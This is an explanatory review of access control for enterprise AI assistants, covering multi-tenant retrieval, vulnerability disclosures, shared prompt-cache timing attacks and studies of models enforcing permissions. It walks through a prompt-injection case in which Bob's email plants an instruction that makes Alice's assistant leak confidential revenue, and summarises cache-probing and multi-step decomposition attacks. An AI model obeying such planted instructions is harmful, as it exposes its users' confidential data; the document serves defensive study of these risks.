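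Some databases build labels into the links of the index. This works well for tenants, because a document rarely moves from one company to another, but less well for individual permissions. *RACORN* notes that such indexes can't represent a list of permitted items drawn up for a single query, and that access rights change while the index is in use.

Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector, Qdrant or Milvus, which they say keep recall at 100% at every size by filtering during the search. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) instead describes pgvector as filtering after the search when it uses a common type of linked index, and as likely to miss results when few items pass the filter. The disagreement matters in practice because Red Hat offers pgvector as one of the stores for OGX. A company can settle it for its own data by searching as its smallest tenant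 and counting the results.

### When the code skips the check

An access policy protects data only if every request is checked against it. Before a fix in December 2025, Llama Stack sent requests to read, update or delete document stores straight to the database software, bypassing the component that checks permissions, so users could reach stores they had no right to. The developers rerouted all such requests through the check and added tests to confirm that the software never contacts the database after a refusal.

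Databases can also fail to separate tenants. ChromaDB, one of the stores that OGX supports, had two such flaws in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-45831* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a ChromaDB component that checked whether a user held a permission but not which tenant it applied to. OSV's *CVE-2026-45832* covers an older part of ChromaDB's interface that didn't pass the tenant to the permission check at all. OGX's own check would still block someone who can reach ChromaDB only through OGX, but it wouldn't help if customers could also connect to the database directly.

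Moving the loop to the server makes the server a more attractive target. In September 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-85666* (2026) disclosed that OGX would contact a tool at any address given in a request, including addresses inside the company's private network. The code had a guard against private addresses but didn't apply it to tools. The default starter configuration required no sign-in, so an outsider could exploit the flaw without an account. The architecture treats everything inside the server as trusted, and its threat model doesn't cover a compromised server process.

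### Shared models or a separate stack for each customer

The straightforward alternative is to give every customer a separate copy of everything. With N customers and M models, that takes N·M model endpoints (running copies of a model that accept requests). OGX needs only M because all customers share the same ones. For 40 customers and three models, that means three endpoints instead of 120.

Arceo and Narsing describe this as a fall in cost from O(N·M) to O(M), which slightly overstates the savings. Forty customers send the same number of questions whether or not they share a system, and a busy endpoint needs more machines. The savings come from using capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so they are largest with many small customers who rarely send questions at the same time.

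Separate instances also need a working boundary between them. OGX can run as one shared instance, one instance per tenant, or a mixture of the two. NVD's *CVE-2025-12805*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that network settings in Red Hat OpenShift AI did not stop a user in one namespace from connecting to another user's Llama Stack instance and possibly reading or changing its data.

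A middle course is to share the expensive models but separate each tenant's documents. *Succeeding at Scale* (2026) describes a design in which all tenants use one search model, but each has its own document index and a small add-on to the model, trained only on that tenant's queries. A search in one tenant's index can't return another tenant's documents, which removes the crowding in Tom's example. But the index still contains both the pay policy and the salary review, so the software has to check whether Tom or Ines is asking.

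Arceo and Narsing advise against using their architecture for public data, for a single tenant, or for organisations that already run separate infrastructure for each tenant.

### What the permission check does not cover

The design controls what enters the context, but a model also stores information in its weights, the numbers fixed during training. If the hosting firm trained the shared model on one customer's support tickets, the model could repeat them to another customer without any search. A separate model for each tenant would prevent this, but Arceo and Narsing consider it impractical at scale. A simpler precaution is not to train the shared model on anyone's confidential data.

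The threat model also leaves out insiders. A hosting firm employee with access to the infrastructure could read the document store without going through the assistant, so customers have to trust the operator or run the system themselves.

Two more exclusions are model extraction and side channels. In model extraction, an attacker collects a model's answers to build a copy of it. A side channel reveals information through something other than the answer, such as how long the answer takes to arrive. When tenants share a model, the best-studied side channel is the prompt cache.

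### Prompt caches shared between customers

A model has to process the entire context before it can write anything. Many requests begin with the same text, such as the developer's standing instructions, so providers save the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt starts with exactly the same text. This is called prompt caching, and it makes answers start sooner. If customers share a cache, one of them can guess how another's prompt begins and submit that text. An unusually quick reply suggests that the guess is right. Permission checks on documents don't prevent this, because the attacker never requests a document.

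Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. They sent a long prompt of random letters from one account, sent another prompt with the same beginning from a second account, and compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts. They found caching at eight providers. At seven, unrelated customers shared a cache, which an outsider could detect. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, where the shared cache belonged to an embedding model and not to the chat models tested. This still matters for RAG, because the embedding model processes every document and every question.

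Detecting a known text is much easier than recovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues couldn't extract other people's prompts in practice, because one wrong guess ends the match and each attempt puts the attacker's own text into the cache, which spoils the next measurement. They thought a standard form with a few personal details filled in would be an easier target. Other researchers have had more success in experiments, and *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) lists three attacks that reconstructed prompts from shared caches.

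At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported their findings, such as ending the sharing between organisations or documenting their policies. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper appeared. Providers' rules have since become stricter:

- **OpenAI** doesn't share caches between organisations. A firm that serves several customers from one account can give each customer a separate cache key, which OpenAI says helps prevent one customer from probing for another's text.
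- **Anthropic** went further on 5 February 2026, when it began to separate caches by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* adds that on Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI the boundary remains the whole organisation.

These rules protect the provider's direct customers, but a company often reaches a model through an intermediary. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. All three providers kept accounts apart when Fahey connected directly. When requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many providers, one user's prompts could produce cache hits for another at all three. The leak was clear at Groq and Fireworks but small at OpenAI, where 4.8% of probes hit. OpenRouter had been sending everyone's requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated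 them as coming from a single customer. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own credentials.

An assistant with a service account hides Tom from the payroll system in the same way, and a firm that runs OGX for 40 customers on one OpenAI account would hide those customers from OpenAI. A firm that hosts its own model can still have this problem. OGX can use vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, and *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that vLLM's prompt cache spans all tenants by default. *Governing the KV Cache* traces the weakness to the way such software looks up saved results by text alone, regardless of who sent it. The usual remedy is a salt, an extra value mixed into the lookup so that the same text from two tenants no longer matches. vLLM supports salts, but the operator has to turn them on.

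Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, show that a provider can't secure a shared cache by delaying the quick replies so that they look slow, though this would be cheaper than giving up the cache. A cached prompt frees up time on the machine, so the requests waiting behind it finish earlier, and an attacker can time those instead. Sun and Xiao tested this on their own machine, not on a commercial service. With other traffic at up to half of the machine's capacity, a single attempt almost always revealed whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. They also prove mathematically that customers can't benefit noticeably from each other's cached text without some information leaking, however the provider hides the timing.

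Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for every group that needs protection from the others, chosen by whoever knows where the boundaries are. For an assistant built on OGX, that is the firm running it, because the model provider may see only one account. With separate salts, the model has to process the same standing instructions again for each customer. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes to reduce this repetition by sharing the cache for a common template and adding the salt only where a customer's own text begins. Outsiders could still detect that somebody had used the template, but this matters little if every customer of the assistant receives the same one.

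## Answers that other people will read: checking every participant's permissions

Copilot and OGX both check what the person asking is allowed to read. That is enough if nobody else reads the answer, but employees also use assistants to write emails, edit shared documents and answer questions in team channels. Suppose Ines asks an assistant in a group chat how next year's pay rises will work. She is allowed to open the salary review, so the permission check passes, and Tom reads the answer in the same chat even if he isn't allowed to open the review.

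Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an assistant should use an item only if everyone who will receive the output may read it. All of them work at Microsoft. Their rule adds a few words to the test that Arceo and Narsing apply to each document. The search may return document d only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit for every participant u

As in OGX, ordinary software makes this check before any text reaches the model.

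### Alice's reply to Bob

In the paper's main example, Bob can send email to Alice but can't open anything in her mailbox. He sends her a message about arranging a meeting and plants in it an instruction about a confidential project's revenue. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her mailbox using both her request and Bob's email, and finds the revenue figure. The model follows Bob's instruction and includes the figure in the draft, so Bob receives it when Alice sends the reply. Alice may not catch this by reading the draft first, because the confidential information can appear in a form that looks ordinary.

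Every permission check passes because the assistant works with Alice's delegated authority and Alice may read the figure. The request itself isn't suspicious either. If Alice's manager emailed to ask for the same figure, the assistant should find it. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the content of a request can't distinguish honest uses from malicious ones, because the difference is who is asking.

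They also argue that filters looking for planted instructions miss some of them, and that filters scanning the finished draft have no information about what Bob is allowed to read. They say the attack would also get past CaMeL, a design that stops retrieved text from changing the assistant's plan.

The paper's own rule doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. Bob isn't allowed to read the revenue figure, so the software keeps it out of the context, and the model can't put it in the draft whatever Bob's email contains. The rule also prevents accidental leaks, such as when Bob innocently asks how the project is going and the model includes the revenue figure as relevant detail. The paper works through the attack as an example and doesn't measure how often it succeeds against real products.

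### Leaving an item out, or asking for consent

If Alice reviews each draft before it goes out, the assistant may ask for her consent to use an item that Bob can't open. If the assistant sends emails by itself, the software has to leave the item out.

Consent matters because an ACL records only who may open a file, and people often have good reasons to share a fact from a file with someone who can't open it. For example, a salesperson emailing a quote to a customer may take the price from an internal price list. If the software always excluded that list, the assistant couldn't help with that email.

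Alice could also learn more from a good consent request than from the draft. If she sees that the reply would draw on the project's revenue, which Bob isn't allowed to see, she may wonder why a message about a meeting needs it. But Bhatt and colleagues don't specify what the request should display, and she would learn very little from a bare question about using three restricted items.

The same rule applies to people copied in on an email. Suppose Alice's mailbox holds three relevant items, and she may copy in a colleague, Charlie.

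| Item | Bob may read it | Charlie may read it | Usable in a reply to Bob | Usable if Alice copies in Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project timetable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob's contract | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Project revenue | No | Yes | No | No |

Adding a recipient can shorten the list but never lengthen it. Charlie's access to the revenue doesn't help, because Bob still lacks it. If Alice adds Charlie after the assistant has written the draft, the software needs to check permissions again, since the draft may already contain terms from Bob's contract.

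In a shared document, the participants are all the people who can read it, including those who never edit it. If the whole company can open the document, the assistant may use only sources that the whole company can open.

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation. A finance chief adds an AI agent to a Slack channel, and the agent signs in with the finance chief's credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent's answer shows everyone in the channel what the chief executive earns. Kolhe wants the authorisation software to work out what every channel member is allowed to read before the search begins, then give the agent a credential limited to that material. The agent then couldn't fetch the salaries even if its search were faulty. Kolhe leads product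 strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells software for managing sign-ins and permissions, so the recommendation also promotes Okta's business, but the reasoning matches that of Bhatt and colleagues.

### Models trained on company documents

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller collection of documents, such as a company's contracts, so that the model learns the company's terms and formats. Permission trimming doesn't protect these documents, because the model can repeat or paraphrase them without any search. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose that only people who may read every document in a fine-tuned model's training set may use the model.

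The paper rejects several weaker protections. Removing names and phone numbers from the training data doesn't remove a confidential pay policy. A DLP filter can't tell which training document an answer came from. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, comes closest to a guarantee. But a confidential plan may appear in many related files, and the paper argues that protecting them all as a group would make the model too poor to use.

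Under the rule, the more employees a model serves, the fewer documents it can learn from. A company could train a separate model for each employee on everything that employee may read, but this would cost far too much. A single model for the whole company could learn only from documents open to everyone.

If an administrator already knows who the model is for, the choice is easy. The software goes through the documents once and keeps those that the whole group may open. Without a group in mind, the software has to choose users and documents together. Take three users and five documents:

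| Documents | ACL |
|---|---|
| D1 and D2 | A, B, C |
| D3 and D4 | A, B |
| D5 | A |

Access permissions form a graph with users on one side, documents on the other, and a line from each user to every document that user may open. A biclique is a set of users and a set of documents in which every user has a line to every document. A model trained on the documents in any biclique is safe for the users in it, and the number of lines (users multiplied by documents) is a rough measure of how useful the model will be.

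Finding the largest biclique is hard because the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each extra user. Three users can form seven groups, and thirty can form more than a billion. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Bhatt and colleagues use a heuristic that tries only the groups that already appear as some document's ACL. For each group, it collects all the documents that every member can open, then looks for anyone else who can open all of them. It discards combinations with too few users or documents and keeps the one with the most user–document pairs.

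| Candidate group | Documents open to the whole group | User–document pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | D1, D2 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| A, B | D1, D2, D3, D4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| A | D1, D2, D3, D4, D5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The method picks A and B and trains the model on four documents, leaving out D5. C can't use the model.

The shortcut can miss the best combination. Suppose a company has three documents with the ACLs {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, E}. The members of each group can all open only one document in common, so each group scores 3. A and B can both open all three documents, which would score 6, but the method never tries that pair because no document has exactly that ACL. The result is still secure but less useful than it could be. Bhatt and colleagues expect the shortcut to do well in companies, where a few groups usually control access to many documents. That pattern also keeps the amount of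 computation manageable. For example, 10,000 documents with 50 different ACLs would need about 500,000 comparisons.

Counting pairs treats all users and documents as equally important. If C is the lawyer who asked for the model, a score of 8 does not help C. The paper suggests giving important users and documents more weight, but leaves this for later work.

### What Copilot Tuning adopted

Microsoft offers an early version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning models on a company's own files. According to Microsoft, the person building the model selects SharePoint files and the security groups that should have access to the model. The software excludes any file that those groups can't open and suggests other groups that would let the model train on more of the files. Only members of the chosen groups can use the finished model.

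Few companies have been able to try Copilot Tuning, because the preview that began in April 2026 was open only to organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. According to itelio's *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, tuning would stop by 20 August while Microsoft moved it to Copilot Studio. Microsoft planned a new preview from September and general release from December. Agents with fine-tuned models were to keep working in the meantime.

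Permissions that change after training are a harder problem. Microsoft says Copilot Tuning copies the selected files and their current ACLs, and doesn't update the copy. DLP rules on the original files don't apply to the copy. Suppose the owner of D3 removes B from its ACL a month after training. The model has already learned from D3, so under the paper's rule the company must either remove B's access to the model or retrain it without D3. Microsoft says tuned agents honour the ACLs of their training data, but its administrator guide describes no automatic step for removing B's access in this case. If B had instead left the security group that has access to the model, B would lose access.

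### Where the rule becomes hard to use

The more people who will read an answer, the fewer documents the assistant can use to write it. If each person can open 80% of the relevant documents, independently of the others, two people will have 64% in common and ten people only 11%. Real colleagues' permissions overlap more, but in a large, mixed channel the assistant may still be able to use little beyond company-wide announcements. Bhatt and colleagues accept this trade-off for fine-tuned models, and for searches they offer consent as a way around it. They don't report how much useful material remains under their rule, or how much worse the answers become.

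An assistant could avoid the shrinkage by answering each person separately. In *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for assistants with several users, a planning step receives each user's authorisation already decided. It then assigns authorised users a full answer and everyone else a polite refusal with an offer of other help. Ines would get the pay figures, and Tom might get an offer to explain the general policy. The refusal must not mention who has access, since that would reveal part of the ACL. This approach suits a chat in which the assistant can reply privately, but not an email to both Ines and Tom, because they would receive the same text.

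Recipients outside the company usually have no entry in its ACLs. If Bob is a customer, no fine-tuned model will be accessible to both him and Alice, and Bhatt and colleagues say the system must then use a general-purpose public model. Under the rule, the system can use only those of Alice's documents that the company has already shared with Bob, plus any others she agrees to use. A sensible system would probably treat their earlier emails to each other as accessible to both, since Bob already has them, but the paper doesn't specify this.

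An employee who writes mainly to customers could therefore face consent requests all day, and people who see the same request repeatedly tend to approve it without reading. Bhatt and colleagues don't discuss this, which leaves a gap in their argument, because they reject other defences for working only some of the time, and a tired user's approval is no more reliable than a filter. Their guarantee holds when the software excludes an item, but if the software can ask Alice for approval instead, the guarantee depends on her attention.

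An answer's readers can also change after the assistant writes it. Someone who joins a channel next month may be able to read today's messages, and a document can gain new readers at any time. Bhatt and colleagues list ACLs that change over time as an open problem, along with incorrect ACLs, such as the one that opens the restructuring notes to everyone.

### Whose permissions apply in a shared channel

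Vendors of workplace assistants handle this differently. In Microsoft Teams, users can add Copilot to a group chat, which Microsoft describes as a public preview feature. Copilot answers from the data of the person who asks. Everyone in the chat sees the answer immediately if it comes from the web or if they can all open its sources. Otherwise, only the asker sees a preview, which they can approve or reject. Microsoft also shows the asker a preview when an answer may draw on their personal memory, which is what Copilot has stored about them.

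If Ines asked about pay rises and Copilot used the salary review, Tom would see the answer only if she approved it. This resembles the paper's consent option, except that the model has already used the restricted source and Ines has to judge the finished text, so she could miss the same kind of leak that Alice might miss in her draft. If Ines rejects the answer, everyone in the chat gets a message that a response could not be shared, which may lead Tom to guess that Copilot found something he isn't supposed to see.

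Slack says that Slackbot, its built-in assistant, also answers using only information the asker can view. But Slack invites teams to tag Slackbot into a channel so that everyone gets the same answer, while promising that it will surface only "what you have access to". That promise is clear in a private conversation but ambiguous in a channel, where "you" may refer to twenty people with different permissions.

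Channel Expert, an earlier Slack product, largely avoided the problem by answering only from the data of the channel it belonged to, which the channel's members could generally read already. This restriction made it safer but less useful. Customers have been unable to add it since 4 May 2026, and Slack now directs them to Slackbot.

The automation company Workato relies on the customer setting up its agent to choose sources that are appropriate for everyone in the channel. Workato's *Channel support* warns that anything the agent retrieves may be visible to every member.

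Anthropic attaches permissions to the channel. Its *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that when several people direct an assistant together, no one person's permissions are always the right ones to use. Claude Tag, which brings Anthropic's Claude model into Slack, therefore has its own accounts, and an administrator decides what those accounts can reach from each channel. According to Anthropic, Claude can do the same things for everyone in a channel. A member who can't open a code repository can still ask Claude to read it if the administrator has given the channel access.

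Anthropic admits that this is unusual. The arrangement creates the conditions for a confused deputy, although the administrator chooses it openly and can confine it to one channel. The design rules out part of Kolhe's scenario, because the finance chief's personal connections work only in direct messages. The analyst could still learn the salaries if an administrator connected the HR system to the channel.

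To prevent this, administrators can limit a channel to what its least-privileged member may see. That works when each person can see everything that anyone with fewer permissions can see. Ines and Tom can each open four of the five documents, but Ines can't open the customer email and Tom can't open the salary review. Neither is the least privileged, and only the three documents they can both open are safe for a channel that includes them both. The administrator would have to work out that overlap by hand and revise it whenever somebody joined. Anthropic also reports that the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start, which is a reason not to restrict channels this tightly.

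By default, Anthropic lets anyone in the connected Slack workspace use Claude in a channel, though the customer can restrict this. Anthropic also plans an optional check under which Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requesting user's permissions allowed it. With that check, Tom couldn't use the channel to request the salary review, but if Ines requested it there, he could still read the answer.

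## Asking the model itself to enforce permissions

Copilot, OGX and the participant rule all use ordinary software to decide which documents reach the model. Some researchers instead let the model see restricted material, or have it judge requests for that material, and rely on it to withhold what the user shouldn't learn. This might fill gaps that document permissions leave, but models can leak what is in their context.

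### Secrets that document permissions don't cover

A quarterly report may contain both revenue trends that any analyst can see and merger plans meant only for executives, but an access control list (ACL) grants or denies access to the whole file. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contextual Candour* that an organisation with millions of documents can't split them all into separately labelled parts. They instead train the model to give each role only as much detail as it is allowed. During training, a second model scores each answer and penalises facts above the user's access level, even when the answer paraphrases or rounds them.

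Srivastav and colleagues tested three models on invented company records and on clinical notes. After training, 6–17% of answers about the company records and 10–38% of answers about the clinical notes contained at least one forbidden fact. Prompting and the other baselines leaked in roughly 30–65% of answers. These averages include fully authorised users, to whom nothing can leak, so the rates for restricted users are higher. The tests did not include attempts to trick the model about the user's role.

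Labels can also be missing or wrong. The ACL on the restructuring notes lets Tom read them, but a model might detect that a list of job cuts is odd to show a salesperson.

Permissions are harder still to enforce when the assistant infers something new from documents the user is allowed to read. Suppose Tom is allowed to open a notice that the lease on the Leeds office ends in March, and a calendar in which HR meets an employment lawyer there every week. Neither item mentions a closure, but an assistant that reads both might tell him that the office will close. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the problem formally as an assistant combining documents d₁ to dⱼ, each of which the user is allowed to read, into a result r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ). No ACL can determine whether the user is allowed to see r, because r didn't exist until the assistant wrote it. The paper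 calls the problem unsolved in the general case, and cites an attack that split legitimate requests into steps that were each harmless but together broke the security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

Database designers have faced this problem before. For example, someone who asks for a department's average salary before and after one person joins can work out the newcomer's pay. Databases can audit queries or add noise to the answers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that these remedies don't carry over to an assistant that combines emails, tickets and calendars in ordinary language.

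It isn't clear that a model would do better. To avoid revealing the Leeds closure, it would need information that the closure is secret, and permission trimming has removed the file containing that information. The company could give the model a list of subjects to avoid, but then the list would be a secret in the context. Srivastav and colleagues didn't test this problem, because they built their records so that nobody could infer restricted facts from permitted ones.

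### Filtering questions and answers with a model

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for company documents that uses a model to check both the question and the answer. The system first gives the model a short description of every role and has it list the roles whose holders could reasonably ask the question. If the user's role isn't listed, the system refuses. Otherwise it adds the role to the search query, to favour suitable documents, and the model writes an answer. A fact checker then blocks claims that the documents don't support, and the model checks the finished answer against the user's role. An administrator can change a role by rewriting its description, without any retraining.

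Lorenzo and colleagues tested ARBITER on 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each tagged with the characters who may use it. The correct response was a refusal for 261 of the 389 test questions and an answer for the other 128. The baseline was a fixed filter that compared the user's character with the tags and passed permitted spells to the same model. Of the four small models, Qwen2.5-14B did best, with 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 89%.

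Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. At 85%, ARBITER would make 150 wrong decisions in 1,000 cases like those in the test, and anywhere from none to all of them could be leaks.

F1 combines two measures of the refusals. Precision is the share of refusals that were justified, here 87%. Recall is the share of forbidden questions that the system refused, here 91%. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

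which gives 89%. A single F1 score doesn't separate leaks from wrongful refusals either, but precision and recall together allow an estimate of both:

| Result with Qwen2.5-14B | ARBITER | Fixed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 91% |
| F1 | 89% | 93% |
| Forbidden questions answered, out of 261 | About 24 | About 5 |
| Permitted questions refused, out of 128 | About 35 | About 32 |

Of the 150 wrong decisions, about 60 would be leaks and 90 wrongful refusals. Lorenzo and colleagues describe ARBITER as close to the fixed filter, which is true of the overall scores, but ARBITER leaked about five times as often as the filter. The fixed filter was also at an unusual disadvantage because the model could answer from its general knowledge of a famous game, which it couldn't do with a company's private files.

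Accuracy depends on the mix of questions too. Two-thirds of the test questions were forbidden, while most questions in a real company are permitted. If 950 of 1,000 questions were permitted and the error rates stayed the same, ARBITER would leak information about five times and wrongly refuse about 260 questions, which would lower its accuracy to 73%. The experiment included no hostile questions and didn't measure the delay from the extra steps.

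When forbidden requests are rare, a model can be highly accurate overall and still permit most of them. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) gave models 214 disclosures of medical information from US court cases and asked whether the health-privacy law HIPAA allowed them. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, was right 87.8% of the time, yet it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

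### Refusing to write a database query

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, chose a task in which a program can mark every decision. The model turns an employee's question into a database query, which may use only the tables and columns that the employee's role allows. The researchers added four roles to each of 233 databases from two public collections, Spider and BIRD, and compared three methods:

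- **Prompting:** one model receives the question and the access policy, and either writes the query or refuses.
- **Two-step checking:** one model writes the query without seeing the policy, and a second model checks the query against it.
- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers train a model on examples of permitted queries and correct refusals.

Two-step checking beat prompting for all four models tested. With GPT-4o-mini and no worked examples, it raised F1 for refusals from 80% to 88% on Spider and from 70% to 85% on BIRD. On BIRD it still let through about 5% of forbidden questions, and 23% of its refusals were wrong.

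Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider, where Mistral-7B scored 93% and let through 7% of forbidden questions. On BIRD, which was not used in its training, the same model let through 19% of forbidden questions, and 44% of its refusals were wrong. A company would therefore have to retest such a model on each new database.

Every method did worse with long policies. For two-step checking, F1 fell from 90% with policies of about 2,700 characters to 69% with policies of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that the leak rate for two-step checking rose from 5.5% to 33%, but the same table gives a recall of 97% for the long policies, which implies a leak rate of about 3%. The two leak rates can't both be right if they count the same thing. Precision fell to 53%, so wrongful refusals probably caused much of the decline in F1.

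The study didn't test hostile questions. An ordinary program produced the answer key by comparing each query with the role's permissions, and a database can make the same comparison if it runs the query under the employee's own account. The results therefore measure how well models read a policy, and give little reason to have them enforce it. Klisura and colleagues favour combining models with structured access controls.

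### Writing out the permissions before answering

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check permissions in writing. Users, documents and tools carry permission labels that the model can see. The model must first write down which permissions the request needs, which ones the user holds, and whether they match, and then write an answer or a refusal. The training examples cover users with the right permissions, the wrong ones and none.

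The experiments used three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and five datasets covering knowledge inside the model, supplied documents and tool calls. The trained models refused nearly 100% of unauthorised requests, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused almost none. For authorised users, accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning on tool calls, but two to seven points lower on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. Some of that loss may be due to wrongful refusals, which Li and colleagues don't report separately.

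The hostile tests used questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Some attacks imposed a writing style or cited invented authority, and others used a second model to refine the question repeatedly. At most 0.27% of attacks succeeded against the two larger models, but up to 9% succeeded against the smallest when the user had no permissions.

These figures may be too favourable, because the test counted any response containing the word "Sorry" as a refusal, and a model can refuse and leak in the same response. Klisura and colleagues saw Mistral-7B write "Access Denied" and then carry on with the forbidden query.

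The written check does control the outcome. When Li and colleagues inserted a false step saying that an authorised user lacked permission, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. An attacker would want a false step saying that the permissions match, but the paper reports no test of that.

Ordinary software already has access to the labels that the model compares for documents and tools, and could compare them without error. The method is more useful for knowledge in the model's weights, which is not retrieved through a search that software could filter.

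### Steering the model's internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, which determine what the model writes. Two papers from overlapping teams found that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts its activations in a consistent way, and that software can apply a similar shift directly.

In Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, most of the shift lay along a small number of directions. Their system, Permit, takes the activations h at one layer, about 4,000 numbers, and reduces them to 32. It adjusts those 32 for the user's permission level k and adds the change back:

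h′ = h + α Rᵀ(ψₖ(Rh) − Rh)

Here R picks out the 32 directions, ψₖ is the adjustment learned for level k, and α sets the strength of that adjustment. If α is too low, secrets leak, and if it is too high, permitted information disappears as well. The model's own weights don't change.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, AAAC, that needs no training. It runs sample questions for each department through the model and averages the activations into a reference point called an anchor. For a new question, it measures how far the activations are from the anchor of the user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, the system refuses. In between, it pushes the activations towards the anchor of the user's department and away from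 the others.

Sun and colleagues tested Permit with two models on healthcare records, using four roles and four permission levels. Zhang and colleagues used three models and 11,000 invented questions across five company departments. The table gives the rates of wrongful disclosure. ControlNet is an earlier steering method, and the Permit row covers the better of Permit's two versions.

| Control | Permit's test, ordinary questions | Permit's test, hostile questions | AAAC's test, ordinary questions | AAAC's test, hostile questions |
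|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Not reported | 2.5–4.7% | 89–92% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9% and 42% | 14% | 1.8–3.3% | 28–31% |
| ControlNet | 1% and 18% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Permit | 0% and 2.5% | 1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| AAAC | Not tested | Not tested | 0.5–0.9% | 8–10% |

The two tests can't be compared because Permit's counts every answer that contains a forbidden detail, while AAAC's measures how often restricted terms appear. Permit's test also looks for matching text, so it would pass an answer as safe if it gave a patient's age as "mid-thirties" instead of 35.

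Neither paper reports a rate of wrongful refusal. Permit's answers contained about 80% of the permitted details, at least as many as when the rules were in the prompt. AAAC's answers scored between 75% and 84% for meeting the user's permitted request. One model, Gemma, scored 75%, down from 81% with rules in the prompt.

AAAC's 8–10% under attack is a big improvement on 90%, but an employee can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, an employee who tried ten versions of a question would have about a 61% chance of getting through at least once. Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions, and they acknowledge that their method may struggle with the inference problem when an answer combines information from several departments.

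### Whether a check that sometimes fails can be a boundary

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a model can't be the only security boundary. The meaning of a request depends on its context, so a model may misjudge what it is authorising, and its decision can change from one run to the next. Setting the model to give the same output for the same input doesn't solve this, because an attacker can change the input. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) adds that better prompts and training can make a model enforce permissions more reliably but can't guarantee that it will. Bhatt and colleagues likewise want fixed access checks at every stage.

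Conventional software also fails, as Copilot's DLP rules did for two mail folders, but engineers could trace that fault to a piece of code, correct it and test the correction. If a model wrongly discloses 1% of secrets, nobody has a list of those cases, and retraining may fix some while creating others.

A model can still be useful behind a fixed check. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends fixed controls wherever software outside the model can express the rule, and probabilistic controls to reduce the remaining risk. Sun and colleagues likewise present Permit as an addition to existing access control, not a replacement.

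The reply is sound if the model can withhold material but not grant access. Its mistakes then make the assistant less useful, but they can't expose a document that the fixed check has blocked. In the invented company, permission trimming would keep the salary review from Tom, and a model might also withhold the restructuring notes. If the model wrongly withheld the commission plan, Tom could still open the file himself.

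In the ARBITER figures, the fixed filter alone leaked about five times and wrongly refused about 32 of the 128 permitted questions. As a rough estimate, putting ARBITER behind it would allow at most five leaks but leave between 35 and 67 permitted questions unanswered, depending on how much the two systems' mistakes overlap.

That is only an estimate, because Lorenzo and colleagues ran the fixed filter and ARBITER separately. In Klisura and colleagues' two-step method, one model checks another. Chain-of-Authorization, Permit and AAAC were compared with prompts, classifiers and other ways of controlling a model. None of these experiments measured how many leaks a model catches after a fixed check has run.

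### Letting a model write the labels

Thornton and colleagues tested a model together with a fixed check, but in the opposite order. The model labelled each document once, and the check then enforced the labels. If this worked, it would solve the problem of missing labels without involving the model in individual requests.

The experiment used an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, giving 2,520 combinations of person and document. With labels written by a human, the gate made the intended decision every time. When six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, each wrote the labels instead, the gate released between 9 and 64 of the 2,261 forbidden combinations and blocked between 26 and 100 of the 259 permitted ones, depending on the model and its settings.

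The models classified documents by sensitivity fairly well, matching the human label for 78–86% of them. They were much worse at listing the roles that may read each document, with 23–80% exact matches. Thornton and colleagues explain that the contents of a medical record don't show which staff the clinic has decided to trust with it.

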